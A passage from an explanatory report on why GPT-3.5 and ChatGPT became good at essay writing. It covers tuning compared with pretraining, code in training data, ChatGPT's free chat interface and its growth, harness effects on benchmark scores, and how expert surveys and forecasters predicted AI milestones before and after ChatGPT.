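The inference that the base model was new has held up fairly well. Code-davinci-002 could handle about 8,000 tokens at a time, roughly four times as many as GPT-3. Models of this type do badly on text positions beyond those used in training, so extending GPT-3 that far would have been hard. OpenAI's later statement that it had rebuilt its training system and used GPT-3.5 as a test run also suggests a new model.

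Other parts needed correction. Fu and colleagues first wrote that text-davinci-001 could not reason step by step at all, then accepted from the Google researcher Denny Zhou that it could, though much less well. They also dated text-davinci-002 to May or June 2022, at least a month after OpenAI had announced it. They acknowledged that the weakest row in the table lacked a rigorous comparison of the two RLHF models with text-davinci-002, because ChatGPT was less than a month old and had no interface for automated testing.

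### Tuned models compared with their base

A few months later, Ye and colleagues made some of the missing comparisons by running six of OpenAI's models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. Their results count against the idea that tuning made the models more capable. Text-davinci-002 did better than its base model, code-davinci-002, on two kinds of task, and about the same or worse on the rest. Text-davinci-003, which added RLHF, performed about as well as text-davinci-002 on most tasks.

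In one test, the models had to judge what a review said about a feature of a laptop. With no examples in the prompt, the base model, code-davinci-002, got about 92% right, text-davinci-002 about 86% and text-davinci-003 about 83%. With three examples, the base model got about 96% and text-davinci-003 about 86%. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes responses more human-like but does not directly improve performance. They tested the base model on only 100 items per dataset, so small differences mean little, but the gap between it and text-davinci-003 is fairly large.

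In November 2022, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) reported the broadest comparison of the period, a set of tests known as HELM that covered 30 models from 12 organisations. Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate on the main set of tasks. A tuned model from Anthropic with 52 billion parameters was in the top three, close to an untuned model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion. Text-davinci-002 and the Anthropic model were the only instruction-tuned models in the comparison apart from some much smaller ones from OpenAI, and Liang and colleagues took their success as a sign of the benefits of instruction tuning.

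Every model in HELM had five worked examples in its prompt. These should have helped the base models by showing what sort of answer was wanted, so a better understanding of the request can't fully explain the tuned models' lead. But the tuned models also had different pretraining from their rivals, and Liang and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the test questions were in each model's training text. Ye and colleagues' comparison is a better guide to the effect of tuning because it compares text-davinci-002 with its own base model, code-davinci-002. On that evidence, text-davinci-002 probably ranked first in HELM in large part because of its base model.

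Both studies are consistent with the teachers' marks, because a model can become much better at writing five coherent paragraphs on request without becoming any better at judging laptop reviews.

### Whether training on code helped

Fu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 had learned to reason through problems in written steps from the source code in its pretraining text. Text-davinci-001, which was instruction-tuned but probably trained on little code, was bad at this, while the models built on code-davinci-002 were good at it. Google's PaLM could do it too, and Fu and colleagues put the share of code in its training text at 5% to 8%. They also reported a suggestion from Peter Liu of Google, which might matter more for essays, that code might teach a model to use text from much earlier in a document. Predicting the next word of ordinary prose mostly requires the last few words, whereas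 code often refers back to something many lines earlier. Fu and colleagues stressed that all this was correlation and that they had no hard evidence.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, tested the idea by pretraining models that differed only in their mix of English web text and code. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90% of the English with code. In another, they kept all the English and added code, up to half of the total. They trained five models for each mix, from different random starting points, to separate the effect of code from chance.

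More code made the models better at arithmetic and at tasks with a formal output, such as turning "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula. It could make them worse at tasks that depended on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. Across a wide range of tasks, code raised scores on those where the models did best and widened the spread of results. These models had 374 million parameters, less than 1/400 as many as GPT-3, so the balance of gains and losses might be different in a larger model.

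Other studies also gave mixed results. Petty and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which a model trained on text and code was better at legal, logical and scientific reasoning than one trained on text alone. But the model trained on both was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and found that a moderate share of code, 15% to 25%, was best for reasoning in ordinary language. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared shares of 25%, 35% and 45%. In models with a billion parameters, more code went with lower scores on questions about the physical world and somewhat higher scores on questions about social situations. Correlations across only three shares are fragile, and the paper warns that results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

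OpenAI has not said what share of GPT-3.5's training text was code. The code used to train its first Codex model came to 159 gigabytes, and GPT-3's text came to 570. If OpenAI had combined the two, about 22% of the total would have been code, which is within the range that the pooled study favours, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did anything like this. None of these experiments measured essay writing. The controlled evidence makes it plausible that code helped GPT-3.5 with sums and structured problems, but gives little reason to think that code improved its prose or its knowledge of history.

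### Whether tuning adds abilities or draws them out

*LIMA* (2023) gave a name, the superficial alignment hypothesis, to OpenAI's claim that tuning "unlocks" what a model can already do. The hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which of the many kinds of text it has learned to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough. *LIMA* tested this by tuning LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and answers, with all the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. According to an expert's answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged the tuned model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. This was a strong result for so few examples, though people preferred GPT-4's responses in the other 57%.

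*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) replaced tuning with a prompt. Its method, URIAL, puts a general description of an assistant and as few as three examples of good answers before the user's request. The examples are the same for every request, so they can show the model a style of answering but contain little about the subject. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama-2-70b did better on the paper's measures than versions tuned on demonstrations or with RLHF. URIAL doesn't change the model's parameters, so any ability the answers showed must have come from pretraining and the prompt.

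The same approach had worked less well on GPT-3. With the best prompt OpenAI's researchers could find, GPT-3 still lost 71% of its comparisons with InstructGPT. URIAL's prompt may have been better, and its tests used different judges and requests. But the base models of 2023 may also have been easier to prompt than GPT-3, in which case better pretraining had made tuning less necessary. The URIAL results are therefore good evidence about the models of 2023, but weaker evidence that GPT-3 needed only the right prompt.

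InstructGPT's behaviour in other languages is more direct evidence of what GPT-3 had already learned. Given a French prompt for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. More than 96% of the tuning data was in English, so InstructGPT can hardly have learned French from it. GPT-3 could also answer a question about a short piece of code about half the time, and InstructGPT was more reliable at such tasks. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the point, but they did not select among the outputs.

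Critics of the hypothesis doubt that such results prove as much as they seem to. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the earlier studies only show how far superficial methods can go, and leave open how much of what tuning does is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the hypothesis too vague, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" and supporters had been measuring different things, such as how few examples a model needs, how few parameters have to change, or whether a prompt alone is enough. It offers a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Fu and colleagues' argument from the small size of the tuning data is also weak, because a few thousand examples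 could teach a model a simple and useful rule, such as to answer every part of the question, even though they couldn't teach it French.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because software can check the answers. If a tuned model has learned to solve new problems, its base model should fail at them no matter how many times it tries. Researchers let both models make k attempts at each problem and count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, a measure called pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure on several families of models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. It found that the base models could already produce all the lines of reasoning that the trained models used, and could solve some problems that the trained models no longer could.

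Suppose, for example, that training raises the chance of solving problem A in one attempt from 2% to 60%, but lowers it for problem B from 1% to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does far better. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves A more than 99% of the time and B about 92% of the time, while the trained model never solves B.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts this result for the usual method of training. The algorithm learns by rewarding successful attempts, so if the model never solves a problem by chance, there is nothing to reward. Training therefore improves only what the model can already do sometimes. If GPT-3 could never have written the frog story, this method could not have taught it to. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned progression through the problems, can get past this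 limit. If so, "tuning only elicits" is true only of particular methods. OpenAI's method of 2022 also used demonstrations written by contractors, which these experiments often lack. A demonstration can show a model something it would never have produced by itself.

No one has published a pass@k test for essays, in which teachers would mark hundreds of attempts by GPT-3 and InstructGPT at the same question. The better of GPT-3's two attempts in EduRef's history test got a B-minus, which suggests that in 2021 it could write a passable essay on some questions within a few attempts. But a student would have to read all the attempts to find a good one, because software can't pick out the best of 256 essays as it can the right answer to a mathematics problem. A model that wrote a good essay on the first attempt was therefore about as useful to students as one with a new ability.

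## The effect of releasing a free chat interface

A model that can write a passable essay is useful to students only if they can access it. OpenAI, which released ChatGPT on a free web page, has provided some of the best evidence both for and against the view that access to models changed more than their ability did.

### What ChatGPT's makers said

John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led ChatGPT's development, told MIT Technology Review in March 2023 that the models' raw capabilities did not "differ substantially" on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Leike added that OpenAI had offered the same basic models on its API for almost a year. Nobody outside the company had better information. The results of the short exercises that Ye and colleagues ran also support this account.

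For essays, though, "almost a year" is too long. Going by Liu and colleagues' discard rates, the big gain in reliability came with text-davinci-003, which went on sale only two days before ChatGPT appeared. Standard benchmarks mostly test short answers, so a model that had long been on sale could score about as well as ChatGPT without writing essays as reliably.

Schulman told Manke, who interviewed him for the University of California, that ChatGPT's first testers, 30 or 40 friends and family members, had "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI turned for a while to building expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data, and it released the general one almost as a last resort. Fedus, however,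 remembered the test as a sign that people might really enjoy ChatGPT.

Willison (2023), a software developer, quotes a press account of a betting pool in which OpenAI employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but more than a million people used it in the first five days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

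Some of OpenAI's staff would probably have bet higher if they had thought ChatGPT was a great advance, but they were comparing it with GPT-4, which had finished training that August. Schulman said that this was why nobody at the company was very excited about a chatbot built on a weaker model. Most of the public had never used even GPT-3.

### How fast it grew

In *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, Thompson (2022) quotes a June 2022 post in which Altman said GPT-3 took about 24 months to reach a million sign-ups. That is roughly 150 times as long as the five days ChatGPT took.

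Much of this contrast comes from the terms of access. According to Thompson's timeline, GPT-3 was in private beta from June 2020 to November 2021, so OpenAI limited who could sign up for about 17 of those 24 months. GPT-3 also cost money and took some skill to prompt. Documents that Kahn saw projected OpenAI's 2022 revenue at just under $30 million, which suggests that the paying audience was small. ChatGPT was free to use, and Altman put OpenAI's computing cost at "single-digit cents" per chat. Kahn reports that within 24 hours, lots of students were using it to do their homework.

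Outside estimates of ChatGPT's later growth vary widely. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) repeated the best-known figure, 100 million users in January 2023. Thompson traces that figure to the bank UBS. The investment firm Ark estimated 10 million daily users. Both could be right if the average user came about three days a month. But Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* gave a total of only "5 million-plus" in early 2023, a twentieth of UBS's figure. ChatGPT's servers still could not handle everyone who tried to use it, so even an accurate count would have understated demand. Thompson also converts 1.6 billion visits in March 2023 into 13.968 billion hours of chatting. That would be almost nine hours per visit, so the figure is probably in minutes.

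An exact count still wouldn't measure how well the model wrote. Schulman thought that ChatGPT spread partly because people showed one another how to use it and got ideas from what others had done. In the days after the release, he saw his Twitter feed fill up with screenshots. Growth of this kind is very sensitive to small differences. Suppose that each user brings in r more users on average. After n rounds, the total number of users for each original one is

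T = 1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ

If each user brings in an average of 0.9 new users, the total starting from one user levels off at about 10. If the average is 1.1, the total is about 1,280 after 50 rounds and still growing. A slightly better model, a lower price or an easier sign-up page could each raise the average from 0.9 to 1.1, and it would be impossible to tell from the number of users which one had done it.

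### Free models that did not catch on

Two releases by Meta suggest that a free web page was not enough to make a language model popular. In August 2022 Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 as a free online demo in the United States. It drew attention mainly for odd and offensive remarks, and was never nearly as popular as ChatGPT. In mid-November Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers that could write review articles and encyclopedia entries. Scientists soon posted examples of convincing nonsense and invented references, and Meta took the demo down after three days, less than two weeks before ChatGPT went online.

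Conversation alone was not enough either. In Patel's 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman said he thought Meena and LaMDA, two chatbots Google made before ChatGPT, were really good at chat. But judging by the examples in Google's papers, they were more for fun, such as taking on a persona, and weren't practical enough to help him rework his code. BlenderBot 3 was also more for conversation than for getting work done.

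Schulman suggested that ChatGPT stood out because it was "maybe slightly above threshold" in how rarely it made things up. OpenAI had checked this before the launch, and ChatGPT seemed a bit more factual than other models in what Schulman called limited evaluations. Galactica fits this explanation, since it failed because it made things up.

But ChatGPT also invented things constantly, as Howell's students found. If there was a threshold, it probably depended on what people used the model for. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool for scientists, who know the literature and check references. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and published a list of its faults, and its first users asked for things like a cookie recipe and a *Seinfeld* script, in which an invented detail does little harm. A student with a short essay due was somewhere in between. Many essays needed no references, and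 a teacher might not check the ones that were there.

The Meta and Google models differed from ChatGPT in their pretraining, their tuning and how their makers presented them to the public, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of a single factor.

### Whether the interface can be separated from the model

A free chat page for the original GPT-3 would have disappointed most visitors, because that model often continued the text of a request instead of answering it. ChatGPT's page could be so simple only because OpenAI had tuned the model to answer requests, so part of the apparent improvement in the interface came from training.

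Building a chat interface also changed what the model learned. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI had its trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and mixed these with the InstructGPT data. Fedus said the conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman gave Patel a likely reason. He thought that asking people to complete a text in a helpful way was too vague, and that it confused both the model and the people producing the training data. But people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave in a conversation, so they could supply more consistent examples.

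One change made the model more accurate about what it could not do. Schulman recalled that early versions would claim to have sent an email or offer to call the user an Uber. OpenAI added about 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it couldn't do such things, and the model generalized from them to other abilities it lacked. OpenAI's launch post gives a related example, a question about Columbus arriving in the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him. OpenAI chose this example to show ChatGPT at its best, but a student with a badly worded essay question might well have noticed the same difference.

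Patel also asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with the tools OpenAI offered to the public. Schulman thought a developer able to tune GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, though not with a single round of training on human-written answers. He also thought text-davinci-003 with a chat window would have been "decently close". That model was good at writing and poetry, he said, but less accurate about facts and its own limits.

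For essays, this estimate is perhaps the strongest support for the access explanation, because it implies that the conversational tuning added little to the writing. But one man made it from memory a year and a half later, and it concerns a model that developers could not have used before 28 November, although they had been able to build on text-davinci-002 since the spring. Altman has said that OpenAI kept urging developers to make a chat product and that nobody quite did, though for a long time the company's rules excluded many kinds of chatbot.

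A chat window can also improve the final essay without any change in the model, though a test that marks only the first answer won't measure the improvement. Schulman said that users could get what they wanted "by going back and forth", as Mollick did when he asked for a longer essay with an ominous ending. According to the launch post, ChatGPT might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question. That is a fault in the model, but a user with a chat window can get around it in a few seconds.

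### The same model in different software

A result from September 2026 shows how much the software around a model can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and pass its moves back. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work. On the same set of games, which ARC Prize calls Semi-Private, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

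| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different settings for reasoning effort. With maximum effort in both, the gap is 36 points, and with low effort it is about 80. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra did far better in the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum. The run behind the 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the one behind the 62.7%.

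The software was only part of the reason, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar experiment, from July, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and ARC Prize tested Astra on a different set of games, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, better software helped both models a great deal, but only Astra, the stronger model, came close to a perfect score.

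TNW also describes how press reports muddled the results. Many, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so a large part of the rise came from the new model and the rest from the new software.

Someone who compared ChatGPT in December 2022 with what they remembered of GPT-3 was making much the same mistake, because both the model and the way of using it had changed. The parallel is loose, since ARC Prize's adapter gave the model a better memory, while ChatGPT's page mostly gave people a way to reach the model. The equivalent test for essays would have put text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT's model behind the same free chat page, had students use each for the same assignment, and had teachers mark the results.

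## What expert surveys and forecasters had predicted

Models that could write essays were on sale by spring 2022, so machine learning researchers had a better chance than most people of predicting ChatGPT. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, had asked hundreds of them about essays before ChatGPT's release, first in 2016 and again in summer 2022. Hindsight could not have influenced their answers, as it could the memories that researchers later shared with Quanta Magazine.

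### The question about essays

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues emailed 1,634 of these researchers, and 352 replied. One of the survey's 32 milestones was writing a high-school history essay that would earn "high grades" and that plagiarism detectors would not flag. The example question was how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to.

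Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways. Some respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within a fixed period, such as ten years. For the essay milestone, the median answers to the first version were 2, 7 and 15 years, which puts the 50% chance in 2023. Combining both versions gave 2026, the date in the paper's abstract.

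The 2016 survey is famous for the earlier date. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Scott Alexander called its accuracy "mind-boggling" and credited it to a panel of 352 experts. But each respondent saw only some of the milestones, and as few as 24 people gave a forecast for a given milestone. If about half of them got each version of the question, the 2023 date could be the median of a dozen or so answers.

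AI Impacts repeated the survey between 12 June and 3 August 2022, with 738 respondents, nearly all of them new. The essay question was worded the same way. This time the median year respondents gave for an even chance was 2025.

### Whether AI had met the milestone

Alexander dated the essay milestone to 2023, which made the first panel's prediction exactly right and the second's two years too late. Elsewhere in the article, however, he says AI started writing high-school essays in 2022. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had scored the same 32 milestones on 1 March 2023 and judged that the essay milestone had not yet been met.

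Levermore counted ten milestones as met. Alexander, scoring the 2016 panel, counted eleven, the same ten plus the essay.

Part of the disagreement is about the words "high grades". By March 2023 there was plenty of evidence that ChatGPT's essays could pass, and some that they could do better, such as the first-class marks a closely related model had earned in Durham. Evidence from high-school history was weaker. One history teacher had judged two of ChatGPT's essays below average, at 9 out of 20 or lower. Another gave its essay on the whaling question 5 out of 9, a strong pass for British pupils aged 14 to 16. She praised the grammar and structure but wanted deeper analysis and more about particular people and companies. But Antony Aumann, a philosopher at Northern Michigan University, had found that easily the best paper in his world religions class came from ChatGPT, though the student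 may have done some of the work.

Levermore also counted only what laboratories had shown in public. GPT-4 came out later that month, in time for Alexander to take it into account. It is unclear how much this matters, since OpenAI's exam results showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in essay writing.

The definition of "feasible" supports an earlier date than either of them used, because it counts a task as feasible once a lab is less than a year away from a model that can do it. If ChatGPT could earn high grades in November 2022, the task had been feasible since November 2021. If only GPT-4, released in March 2023, was good enough, the task had been feasible since March 2022. In both cases it was already feasible when the panel answered in summer 2022, so the correct answer was zero years.

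### How good the 2016 forecasts were

Levermore measured the first panel's accuracy with the Brier score, in a simpler form than the one Du and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

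For the essay milestone, for example, about six and a half years had passed since the survey. Levermore subtracted one year because the definition included "less than a year", so he needed the panel's probability for five and a half years. The panel had given 10% at two years and 50% at seven, and he rounded down to 10%. The penalty is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if AI had not yet met the milestone and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it had.

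The forecast that Alexander admired most would therefore count as one of the panel's worst misses. With 32 milestones, changing the verdict on the essay would raise the average by 0.025, from 0.21 to between 0.23 and 0.24. The miss would be that large because of the rounding, which Levermore acknowledged was unfair to the panel. A straight line between the panel's two answers would give a probability of 38%, with a penalty of 0.14 if AI had not met the essay milestone and 0.38 if it had.

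The panel's score of 0.21 would have been worse if its forecasts had been consistently more cautious or more optimistic. It would have been about 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had come 1.5 times sooner. When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, the score was 0.31. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

That may be too generous. By Levermore's count, ten of the 32 milestones had happened, or 31%. A forecaster who gave every milestone a 31% chance, without knowing anything about the individual tasks, would have scored 0.215, practically the same as the panel. Nobody could have known the right percentage in 2016, but the comparison shows that a score of 0.21 is weak evidence of insight into particular tasks. Levermore's breakdown supports this, since AI had advanced faster than forecast in writing and coding,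 and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

### Why the 2022 panel did worse

Alexander reported that judges had decided ChatGPT met five milestones besides the essay. The 2022 panel had expected these to take four to ten years. Alexander said the actual wait was three months, although ChatGPT was released nearly four months after the survey closed.

| Milestone | 2016 panel's median | 2022 panel's median |
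| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting lists much longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answering simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 |
| Answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 |
| Giving good answers to questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explaining a machine's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 |

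The judges were probably lenient on some of these. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) prints the full wording of the two milestones on factual questions, which require the system to find its answers on the internet and to beat an expert who also has internet access. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it came out, and it often made things up. But even if those two don't count, the panel expected to wait a decade for good answers to questions like "What causes the demographic transition?", and ChatGPT was answering such questions before the end of the year.

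The panel also predicted future dates for things AI had already done. The program Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the panel put the poker milestone in 2027. By Alexander's scoring, AI had learned to sort images into unfamiliar categories and to write simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, but the panel put both in 2025. AI Impacts had kept all the old milestones so that the surveys would match. Alexander suggested that respondents who saw a task AI had already done might have assumed they had misunderstood it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel made similar errors about the tasks ChatGPT was about to do.

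The contrast between the panels is smaller than it looks, however. Alexander found that nine milestones had come earlier than the 2022 panel expected and none later. But he was writing in June 2023, and every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be late. The 2016 panel's dates began in 2019, so some of its milestones could already have been late. Better evidence of a problem with the 2022 forecasts is that the panel had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Even this overstates the number of separate mistakes, because a single product accounted for five of them.

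Alexander's main explanation is that respondents tend to choose a number of years away rather than a calendar date. People who think a problem is hard but not hopeless may answer "about ten years" whenever someone asks, which meant 2026 in 2016 and 2032 in 2022. If AI reaches the milestone in 2022, the first answer looks reasonable and the second absurd, though respondents may have put the same amount of thought into both. The median change between the surveys was three years later. Every date would have moved six years later if respondents had kept strictly to the same number of years away, and none would have moved if they had kept to the same dates.

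The 2016 panel expected machines to be able to write the essay in seven years, around 2023. The 2022 panel expected it in three years, around 2025, which was two years later than the earlier forecast. The expected wait had shortened, so researchers had noticed that machines were getting better at writing, but they underestimated the improvement. Their error of two or three years on the essay was still much smaller than their errors on some of the other language tasks.

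Small changes in wording had large effects on the answers. In 2016, respondents asked when AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song said in ten years, but others asked how likely this was within ten years gave a median of 27.5%. In that survey's most striking inconsistency, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but did not give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2138. These effects can't by themselves explain why the second panel did worse, because both panels got both versions. But they suggest that many respondents made up an answer on the spot, and people without a settled view are most likely to fall back on a round number of years.

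This may be partly because many respondents, though experts in machine learning, worked on problems such as image recognition or robot arms and had no special knowledge of language models. In the survey AI Impacts ran a year later, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

### Other forecasts made before ChatGPT

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) analysed a late 2019 survey of 296 researchers, most of whom answered a few months before OpenAI published GPT-3. The researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2034. Zhang and colleagues calculated that respondents to the 2016 survey had put this date at 2059, 25 years later, and suggested that the recent success of transformers might explain the change.

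The size of that shift is uncertain. Grace and colleagues gave 2049 for the same milestone in the same 2016 survey, and Alexander gave 2046. The differences probably come from how each combined the answers. But even a shift from 2046 to 2034 is large, and it suggests that researchers had seen before GPT-3 that machine writing was improving unusually fast.

On AI in general, Zhang and colleagues' respondents gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same as the 2016 forecast. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed the original 2016 respondents and could match 49 people's answers with their earlier ones. This group's forecast date for machines that could do every task had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the change could easily be chance.

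Metaculus, a website where users compete to make accurate predictions, has possible advantages over a survey of busy researchers. It records each user's accuracy and gives the most accurate users more weight in its combined forecasts. Alexander followed two of its questions about "general AI". The easier one requires a system that can pass the SAT (an American university admission test), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games, among other things. The forecast for it began at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after GPT-3 came out. It then moved about 15 years later, for no reason that Alexander could find. Around April 2022 it fell sharply again, and neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 changed it much after that.

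Most users who commented on the April drop attributed it to Google's new paper on PaLM. One wrote that Google could now improve its results on any language benchmark "by simply adding enough TPUs" (the company's own AI chips). Another argued that the paper only confirmed what the scaling laws already implied, but that this still removed some doubt.

This is useful evidence about the causes of the change in 2022. People who were paying close attention revised their expectations when a larger model appeared, more than seven months before ChatGPT, and hardly revised them when ChatGPT was released. We would expect this if the important advance had come from pretraining and the release mostly let other people see it. But the question wasn't about essays, and the forecast was imprecise, having swung by decades in two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, also cautioned that forecasts often change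 around the time of a big event simply because the event makes people reconsider the question.

Metaculus has a better record on questions that resolve within a year or so. Vasco Grilo, one of its forecasters, compared the site's predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula that estimates how likely an event is from how often it has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points, about 70% as much, on the 56 about AI. Grilo's comparison can't show whether AI is harder to predict or the site's questions about it are harder.

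In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, of the charity Open Philanthropy, built an explicit model to forecast when someone would train a system as capable as a person. She estimated how much computing power the training would take and when somebody would be willing to pay for it. Her median estimate was 2052. In 2022 she publicly moved it to 2040 and gave her reasons, one of which was that the GPT models had impressed her more than she expected.

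Many of the other forecasts collected in 2022 looked too far ahead to show whether people expected a chatbot that could write essays by that December. In the NLP Community Metasurvey, 36% of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%.

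### How views moved after ChatGPT

AI Impacts ran its survey again in October 2023. It invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 took part. Those from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest, so the change in the sample probably had little effect. The table shows the dates by which respondents thought machines would be able to do all human work, both when the question was about tasks and when it was about occupations.

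| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by only one year, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in that period. It moved by thirteen years in the next fourteen months or so. Some of the evidence behind this shift was new in 2023, especially GPT-4. But when the 2022 panel answered, GPT-3's results had been public for two years and PaLM's for about two months. Many researchers apparently changed their minds only after they had used a chatbot or seen people around them use one.

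The forecasts for individual tasks changed much less. According to an earlier version of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 21 of the 32 original milestones moved closer and 11 moved further away, and the average date came one year earlier. This still broke with the earlier pattern, in which forecasts stayed about the same number of years away. Had that pattern continued, the dates would have moved more than a year later.

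### Whether forecasters have improved

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, and an earlier date isn't necessarily better, but we can already check whether the answers are consistent. The gap between the predicted dates for machines doing every task and every occupation shrank from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023, which is still very large for two nearly identical questions. The answers also still depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named a year for an even chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34.

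In the version published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues listed signs that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions. They pointed to these framing effects and to the wide disagreement between respondents, most of whom must therefore be wrong. They still thought AI researchers were among the people best placed to make an educated guess, and that an average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate.

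Progress in mathematics soon suggested that some of the new dates were also too late. The 2023 panel gave AI an even chance of proving publishable theorems within 22 years. In April 2024, Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, reported that AI still trailed people at competition mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Solving competition problems is not the same as finding new theorems, but as with essays, an accurate description of the models went out of date within months.

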